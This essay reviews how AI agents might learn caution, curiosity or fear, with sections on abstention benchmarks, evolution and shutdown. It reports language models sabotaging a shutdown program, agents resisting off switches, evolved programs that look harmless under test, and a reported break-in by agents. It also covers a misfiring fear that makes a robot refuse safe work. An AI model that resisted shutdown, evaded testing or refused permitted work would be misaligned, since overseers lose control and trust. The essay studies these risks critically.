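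### Agents that avoid surprise and agents that seek it

Some agents respond to surprise without estimating danger. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) rewards an agent for making its world predictable. The agent keeps a running model of the states it has met, and its reward for being in state s is log p(s), where p(s) is the probability the model gives to s. Surprise here means improbability, and the reward is its negative. Familiar states give a higher reward, so the agent returns to them, which makes them more familiar still.

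Seeking familiar situations can produce useful behaviour when the world keeps disturbing the agent. In *Tetris*, for example, clearing rows keeps the board looking much the same by stopping unfamiliar piles from building up. Berseth and colleagues report that their agents learned to play *Tetris*, keep a simulated human body from falling and escape enemies in a maze, without a reward for the task. The agents were not told that the enemies were dangerous, but learned to avoid them by practising in a world that contained them.

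Curiosity methods instead encourage agents to seek the unfamiliar. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching situations it had predicted badly, and it got through more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with no other reward. But random events can distract such agents. In a 2018 study by Yuri Burda and colleagues, a television with randomly changing pictures greatly slowed an agent's progress through a maze, because the agent could never learn to predict the next picture.

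Curiosity can also attract an agent to danger. Burda and colleagues found that another curious agent, after collecting the rewards it knew how to get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, kept jumping back and forth over a deadly rolling skull. They suggest that close calls stayed interesting because they were rare in the agent's experience. Curious agents often learn to avoid dying in video games because death sends them back to the start, which they have seen many times. The curiosity reward would encourage dying if death led somewhere new.

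An agent that avoids surprise can come to harm when its familiar situation is the dangerous one. A robot slowly overheating in a corner may stay there because each minute is much like the last and leaving would be surprising. In a calm environment, such an agent may also do nothing. In 2024, Adriana Hugessen and colleagues proposed an agent that learns whether to seek or avoid surprise in its environment, which makes the method useful in more settings.

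### Learning caution and asking for help

*Learning to Be Cautious*, by Montaser Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2021), tries to produce caution without telling the agent which actions are safe. The agent trains several neural networks to predict rewards. Their predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and differ in new ones. The agent then samples N possible reward functions based on these networks and chooses the policy that does best on average over the worst k of them.

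Suppose the agent samples ten reward functions. Eating a strange mushroom is worth 5 in eight of them and −10 in the other two, while leaving it alone is worth 0. A standard agent would average all ten values, get 2, and eat the mushroom. The cautious agent averages only the worst two, gets −10, and leaves it alone. Agents of this kind learned to behave cautiously in a series of small tasks where the safe action became less and less obvious.

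This method uses the disagreement that the driving systems ignore, but it works only when the networks disagree. If a new mushroom resembles edible ones closely enough, all ten reward functions may give it a value of 5.

When no available action seems safe, an agent can ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell study an agent that can consult a mentor and whose objective is to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. This objective is very demanding over time, since an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

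They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn in a standard sense, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, this agent relies on a mentor that knows what is safe.

The guarantee also assumes that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance d apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other can add at most Ld to the risk, where L is a constant. With L at 0.1 and d at 0.02, the added risk is at most 0.2 percentage points. Cane toads look similar to frogs but are far more dangerous to a quoll. A distance based on toxins would satisfy the assumption, but the quoll can't see them.

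### Whether language models stop or ask

A language model can often avoid harm by declining to answer. *AbstentionBench*, by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), tested 20 models on questions they should not have answered outright, including those with false premises, missing information or no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science.

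In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025) blame hallucinations on the way tests score answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing is always worthwhile. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose 1 point on average by answering. Nesse's smoke detector principle follows the same logic.

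OpenAI's 2025 figures show how much this behaviour can vary between models. On a test of factual questions, o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. The two models were right almost equally often, 24% and 22% of the time.

Asking a useful question is harder than declining to answer. *QuestBench*, by Belinda Li and colleagues (2025), gave models problems that lacked one piece of information and had them choose which question to ask. Leading models did well on school mathematics but chose the right question only 40–50% of the time on logic and planning problems.

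Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models as agents that used simulated tools, such as email and banking software, in risky tasks. When the instructions explicitly told the agents to quit partway through a task if they were unsure, their average safety score rose by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The models could evidently recognise some risky situations but did not always stop without being told. However, a language model both simulated the tools and judged the results, so the tests may have missed dangers that this model would not recognise.

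All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. Most also involve missing information, which is easier to set up than an unfamiliar danger. A model that has learned to be cautious when a question is missing a number can still act confidently when it faces a new kind of threat without such an obvious sign.

### Proposals from neuroscience

The most detailed plan for borrowing ideas from brains is the *NeuroAI for AI Safety* roadmap by Mineault and colleagues. To make AI more robust, it proposes making large-scale recordings from the brain's sensory areas and building models that reproduce their responses. It also suggests training simulated animals with realistic bodies to move as real ones do, fine-tuning AI systems on brain data, and working out which internal rewards guide animals. The last idea is the most relevant to safe exploration, because knowing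 those rewards might help explain how animals balance curiosity against danger. The roadmap also proposes detailed simulations of whole brains, better cognitive architectures and the use of neuroscience methods to interpret AI systems.

In 2019, Zhe Li and colleagues trained image-recognition networks to represent pictures more like the visual cortex of mice does, which made the networks better at handling noisy images and images altered to fool them. In 2022, Joel Dapello and colleagues found that training networks to match recordings of monkeys' brain activity also made them somewhat harder to fool. These gains concern small disturbances to familiar images, so they only weakly support the idea that brain data would help with new dangers.

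In 2024, Diego Aldarondo and colleagues trained a simulated rat to imitate the movements of real rats, and its network predicted some of the activity in the real rats' brains. The simulated rat faced no threats, so this was progress towards a realistic model rather than a test of safety. The more ambitious proposals, such as simulating a whole mammalian brain, are still far from being tried.

### Keeping the threat secret from the designers

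Most of these trials took place in simulators, and almost all used dangers the designers already knew about. The training scenes, labels, demonstrations or experts supplied much of the information that an agent would lack when facing a truly new threat. The trials can show that a fear signal changes behaviour, but they provide little evidence on whether it would help against a threat the designers had not foreseen.

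In a 2019 competition, Matthew Crosby and colleagues gave entrants a simulated arena and a list of the objects that could appear in it, but kept the 300 tests secret. Many of the tests were based on experiments with animals. The entrants still knew which objects were harmful, including red zones that ended a test.

A better evaluation would use two teams. The designers would describe the agent's job, build the agent and hand it over with no further changes. The second team would choose the threats only after the handover. Some threats should resemble dangers from training, and others should differ in both how they look and how they cause harm. For a delivery robot, the second team might choose a floor that gives way, a person who gradually teaches it to ignore alarms, or a harmless-looking object that drains its battery. At least one threat should adapt to the agent's behaviour. The robot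 would get one life in each test, because resetting it would let it learn from fatal mistakes.

The second team would also need to include harmless novelties, or an agent that always stops would score best. Suppose there are 90 harmless new situations and 10 dangerous ones, and the team deducts 1 point for each missed opportunity and 20 for each disaster. An agent that always stops loses 90 points, and one that never stops loses 200. An agent that stops for nine of the ten threats and 20 of the harmless novelties loses 40. Both teams should agree on the deductions beforehand, because a large enough deduction for disasters would make always stopping the best strategy.

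To find out whether fear was responsible, the team would also test the same agent without its fear signal, and another that simply had a larger penalty for known disasters. The team would need to test many kinds of threat as well as do many runs, because an agent that survived ten randomly chosen kinds a thousand times each might still fail against about a quarter of the kinds it could meet.

Each threat could be used to test an agent only once, because after the designers had seen the results, they could train the next agent on it. The second team would then have to invent new threats.

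## Arguments for and against taking evolution as a model

New threats arise in nature without anyone designing them, because other species keep evolving new ways to hunt, hide and compete. Lehman and colleagues therefore put some trust in solutions that have lasted. They cite the Lindy effect, an idea the writer Nassim Taleb popularised, which holds that an adaptable solution with a long record of survival is likely to outlast an untested one. One of their examples is the coelacanth, a fish whose lineage has persisted for 400 million years.

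By a common estimate, more than 99% of the species that ever lived are extinct, so anyone who studies only the survivors may mistake luck for robustness.

### Survivors and luck

Suppose a million lineages each have a 50% chance of dying out in every ten-million-year period, regardless of their traits. After 200 million years, about one will be left. It will look very robust, but its chance of dying out in the next period will still be 50%.

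Now suppose half of the lineages are slightly sturdier, with a 40% chance of dying out in each period. After 200 million years, about 18 of these will remain, and probably at most one of the others. So nearly all the survivors are sturdier, but they have also been very lucky, and each still has a 40% chance of dying out in the next period.

The fossil record offers limited support for the Lindy effect. In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that within many groups of animals, an old lineage was about as likely to die out as a young one. He suggested that rivals keep evolving, so no lineage gets safely ahead. This is one of the factors that Lehman and colleagues credit with making life robust. In 2008, Seth Finnegan and colleagues re-examined marine animals and found that extinction risk usually fell with age, but mainly among the youngest genera. Among older ones, age made no difference.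 They warned that gaps in the fossil record might explain part of the pattern.

The most fragile lineages seem to die out early, after which a longer record of survival is little evidence of greater resilience. This weakens the claim that evolved animals are prepared for any threat, but selection can still be useful to engineers. They can keep a copy of every agent that failed and compare it with the survivors, which palaeontologists can rarely do.

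### Learning through deaths

Natural selection improves a lineage by removing animals that do badly. A company can't develop driverless cars the same way, because releasing many designs to find the safest would let the worse ones kill people.

Engineers learn from some fatal mistakes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), argues that aircraft became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. But investigators can find out why one plane crashed and pass the lesson to every airline, so aviation needs far fewer deaths per improvement than evolution does.

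Simulation could avoid real deaths, though it might take an enormous amount of computing. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all animals in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ calculations. Matching that would take 100 trillion training runs of 10²⁷ calculations each. A well-designed search should need much less, since natural selection was not directed at intelligence, but nobody knows how much less.

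The simulator also has to resemble the world. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think reality is far too complicated for any program to capture fully, so an agent has to keep correcting what it has learned. They call this the "big world hypothesis." If they are right, an agent bred in simulation still has to learn after its release, when its mistakes can do real harm.

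Simulated opponents that learn can surprise one another with new tactics even in a simple world, but they can't discover a poison that the simulation's builders left out. Simulation is therefore a more promising way to prepare agents for adversaries than for other kinds of surprise.

In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask argues that agents need less computation if they inherit what others have already learned. Trask is arguing against Sutton, who wants agents to learn from their own experience instead of imitating people. In Trask's view, Sutton's approach amounts to rerunning evolution from scratch, and a model that imitates people avoids most of that computation.

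### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Language models get most of their initial knowledge from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, calls this "crappy evolution" in an interview with Patel, *AGI is still a decade away* (2025). His example of what actual evolution produces is a zebra that runs after its mother minutes after birth. He thinks much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can give a machine a starting point by training it to imitate human writing.

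Karpathy describes large language models as ghosts rather than animals. According to Hua's *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, he suggested in his blog post *Animals vs Ghosts* that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds. A plane flies without flapping its wings, so a machine might handle danger without anything like animal fear.

Patel objected that pretraining supplies knowledge, whereas evolution mainly supplies a way of learning, because DNA is far too small to hold the strength of every connection in a brain. Karpathy replied that pretraining supplies both knowledge and a way of learning. He suspects the knowledge may even hold models back, because they rely on it too much and do badly where the internet has few examples. He would like to remove much of it and keep the ability to solve problems.

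Removing knowledge about dangers from a language model could be a mistake. Text contains warnings about radiation, electricity and deadly mushrooms, so a model trained on it can start with expectations about dangers that no animal's ancestors knew. The model may still lack a reason to act on those expectations. Karpathy points out in *The space of minds* (2025) that failing at any task can mean death for an animal, while language models learn to imitate text, earn rewards for tasks and please users. This is consistent with the agents that became safer once they were instructed to quit when unsure.

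In Patel's *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025), Sutton denies that pretraining provides a prior. He argues that a prior is an initial belief about the truth, so there must be some way to check it. A reinforcement learning agent can check its beliefs against rewards and events, but a language model, he says, has no goal and no right answer to check against. This seems too strong, because a belief learned from text can be true or false before the model tests it, and developers now routinely follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which provides rewards. Sutton accepts that a model can have a goal in mathematics, but says an agent must learn about the physical world from the consequences of its actions.

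He also says that animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, and that imitation is not a basic animal process. The monkeys that learned to fear toy snakes from videos only partly fit this view. They didn't copy an action, and they arguably learned to predict danger from another monkey's panic. But they learned without any trial and error of their own, which might have killed them if the snake had been real.

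Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, suggested a way to tell inherited knowledge from a general ability to learn. People may be good at seeing and moving because evolution gave them excellent priors for those skills. But they also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and their ancestors never practised either. He told Patel that people may therefore have better learning algorithms than machines do. If so, engineers might gain more from finding those algorithms than from copying particular fears. However, evolution would still have produced the algorithms. Skill at programming is also weak evidence about how anyone learns from a danger that may kill on the first encounter, because a beginner can survive thousands of programming mistakes.

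### Emotion as a guide, and how it misfires

Sutskever thinks evolution built emotion into the brain's value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

Experiments partly support this idea. In 1997, Antoine Bechara and colleagues had people choose cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. Healthy players began to sweat before reaching for the bad decks, apparently before they could explain what was wrong with them. Patients with damage to the lower front of the brain did not, and they kept choosing the bad decks. But in 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked healthy players more detailed questions and found that the players usually knew which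 decks were better by the time they favoured them. Emotion may therefore accompany good choices without always guiding them.

Evolved drives can also mislead. A taste for sugar led our ancestors to ripe fruit when calories were scarce, but now it leads people to eat too much. Selection can remove such a drive, but this takes many generations. It may have done so in cats, which eat almost nothing but meat and have a broken gene for tasting sweetness. Sutskever gives hunger as an example of a drive that misfires, but he also argues that emotions work in so many modern situations because they are simple.

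A designed fear would misfire just as a taste for sugar does, because it responds to a cue rather than the harm itself. Suppose engineers make a warehouse robot fear fast-moving objects, which cause most of its collisions. If the warehouse later installs fast but well-guarded conveyor belts, the robot may refuse to work near them. It will also carry on as usual if a battery starts leaking an invisible gas.

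Engineers could correct a robot's mistaken fear of conveyor belts in a day, but only if they noticed it. People who eat too much sugar can see the effects, but a robot that avoids conveyor belts never collects evidence that they are safe, and its lack of accidents may look like success. Its operators would need to record what it avoids and regularly check a sample of those cases.

### Fear of being switched off

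The most worrying way a fear response could misfire is if an agent feared its own destruction and treated its operators as a threat. This fear would add to a reason that even a fearless agent could have to resist being switched off, since, as Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running.

Suppose a delivery robot expects 10 more units of reward from finishing its round, and its designers deduct 12 for blocking the off switch, so it has no reason to resist. If they also make it fear being switched off, by deducting 5 when that happens, it avoids a loss of 15 by resisting and loses 12. The designers could raise the deduction for resisting, but they would have to get the balance right in every situation, including ones they had not imagined.

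An agent could accidentally learn to fear being switched off. Lipton and colleagues' fear model learned to recognise the moments before a catastrophe. If an agent's designers counted a loss of power as a catastrophe, such a model could learn to treat a person reaching for the switch as a warning sign.

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research reported that several language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown program to finish a simple task, even when told not to interfere. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind then found that the models they tested stopped doing this when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Confusion about priorities therefore seems a better explanation than a drive to survive, at least for those models. But it also means that a designer can't prevent resistance to shutdown just by leaving out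 fear.

Designers could instead make an agent fear causing harm. In 2020, Alexander Turner and colleagues penalised agents for actions that greatly changed their ability to achieve a range of other goals. In small simulated worlds, this discouraged irreversible damage, and in one of them the agent left its off switch alone. However, an agent that fears causing harm might still resist being switched off if it believed this would hurt someone, and it would sometimes be right, for example if it were driving a car in the middle of a motorway.

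Harm is also harder to detect than a cliff edge. Evolution made people care about their standing with others, even though they have no sensor for it as they do for smell. Sutskever told Patel that he knows of no good explanation for how it did so. He considered whether genes mark a fixed place in the brain as important, but rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain can develop the usual regions in the other half. Engineers therefore have no known biological mechanism for concern about harm that they can copy.

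Uncertainty can lead an agent to accept shutdown without any fear. In a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a robot is unsure whether its plan is good for a person who can switch it off. Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. If the robot goes ahead, the average result is −2. If it leaves the switch alone and the person correctly stops only bad plans, the average is 6. The robot loses this incentive to leave the switch alone if it becomes certain about the plan, and it may have an incentive to disable the switch if the person often makes mistakes.

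### Selection for selfish systems

Selection might give an agent a drive to survive even if no designer does. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection to AI. Individuals must vary, their traits must affect how many copies they leave, and the copies must inherit those traits. AI systems meet these conditions because they differ and developers copy the successful ones. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, Hendrycks concludes that the most influential systems will tend to be selfish, which will erode human control.

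One difficulty is that a trait can spread without making its owner selfish in the ordinary sense. Genes for parental care, for example, spread because parents make sacrifices for their young. Similarly, a helpful AI system might spread because people like using it.

Boudry and Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine* that Lewontin's conditions are minimal and also cover the breeding of farm animals. AI developers plan changes, make large leaps and borrow features from unrelated systems, so they are more like breeders than like a wild environment. Breeders can select for docility. In an experiment that Dmitry Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959, researchers bred only the tamest foxes, and within six generations some of the cubs whined for human attention.

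But breeders can select only for traits they can observe. The self-copying programs in Charles Ofria's experiment evolved to look harmless during his test. Companies also select for popularity, which Karpathy thinks makes language models flatter their users. Human control over selection is therefore a good reply to the claim that AI systems must become selfish, but it doesn't guarantee the traits people want.

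Boudry and Friederich agree with the other side that superintelligent systems would be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision and competed to survive, because they would resist being switched off. Two months after Boudry returned to the subject in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in showed that agents can go beyond what people have authorised, but reproducing on their own would be a further step.

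This is especially a problem for anyone who wants to breed robust agents in artificial worlds. If those worlds favor whatever persists, as nature does, they recreate the kind of selection that both sides consider dangerous. Breeders would have to control which agents leave the simulation and test them for more than their ability to survive.

### Many copies of one model

Natural selection works on varied individuals, but a company can run millions of copies of one model, so one flaw can affect them all. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers because they were all running the same software.

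Suppose a new threat has a 1% chance of defeating any given agent, and a company has 1,000 agents:

| | Identical agents | Agents that fail independently |
|---|---|---|
| Average number defeated | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that all fail | 1% | Practically zero |
| Chance that at least one fails | 1% | 99.996% |

Variety among agents is valuable if a company can cope with losing a few of them but not all, as with delivery robots. It is harmful if a single failure is enough to cause a disaster. For example, if each agent guards a different door to the same dangerous laboratory, variety gives an attacker more chances to find a weak one. Identical agents are also easier to repair, because one correction fixes them all.

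Failures in real systems are rarely independent. Lehman and colleagues cite the mortgage crisis of 2007, which partly resulted from assuming that defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, apparently because some parts of the task were hard for everyone.

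Models from different companies may be less varied than they seem. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two language models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would agree a third of the time. Sutskever attributes the similarity to pretraining, because companies train on much the same data, and says models begin to differ in later training.

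Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar systems algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that it can do harm even without a dramatic failure. In their model of hiring, two firms can each choose the more accurate way of ranking applicants and still hire worse employees overall than if they had used less accurate but independent judgements.

To copy the variety that evolution produces, developers would have to vary the training data and methods, then check that the agents fail in different situations. Giving copies of one model different names or instructions would probably not be enough.

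### Minai's case for animal-like machines

In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, defends biological models despite the dangers of self-preservation. He argues that a generally intelligent agent needs autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning to be useful, but that these qualities also allow it to deceive, disobey and cause harm. He concludes that people should give up on perfect control and hope at best for "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. He says this is all people already expect from well-behaved humans and trained animals.

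Minai regards self-preservation as a basic drive of any generally intelligent agent, and one that gives rise to other drives, such as avoiding risk. He would make agents' minds and drives more like those of animals so that people and agents could understand each other better. He would also teach values in stages from the start, the way owners house-train a puppy. He compares the current practice of adding good behaviour after pretraining to civilising an adult raised by wolves.

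One argument against taking evolution as a model is that agents can avoid at least some dangers without a survival drive. The planning agent that avoided a robot about as well as mice did had nothing like fear. Another is that a machine's resemblance to an animal could mislead people. If a machine behaves like a frightened dog, its behaviour might still have quite different causes, and Karpathy warns that people who think of language models as animals will misunderstand them.

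Minai expects millions or billions of independent agents, and with that many, "almost always acceptable" may not be good enough. If a million agents each made 1,000 decisions a day and 99.999% were acceptable, 10,000 a day would still be unacceptable. He calls adding kill switches to such agents "both counterproductive and futile", but this depends on his forecast that they will operate independently in the world. It is a weaker argument against off switches for models that run on a company's own computers.

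He also asks whether developers could limit themselves to a set of well-understood kinds of agent, comparable to species. This would make agents easier to study but could increase the risk that many fail in the same way, unless the agents within each kind varied as animals within a species do.

Minai reports no experiments, but developers could test his proposal for teaching values in stages, and the test would not require giving an agent any fear for itself. They could train two agents on the same material, teaching one its values throughout training and the other only at the end, then compare how often each causes harm in situations new to both.
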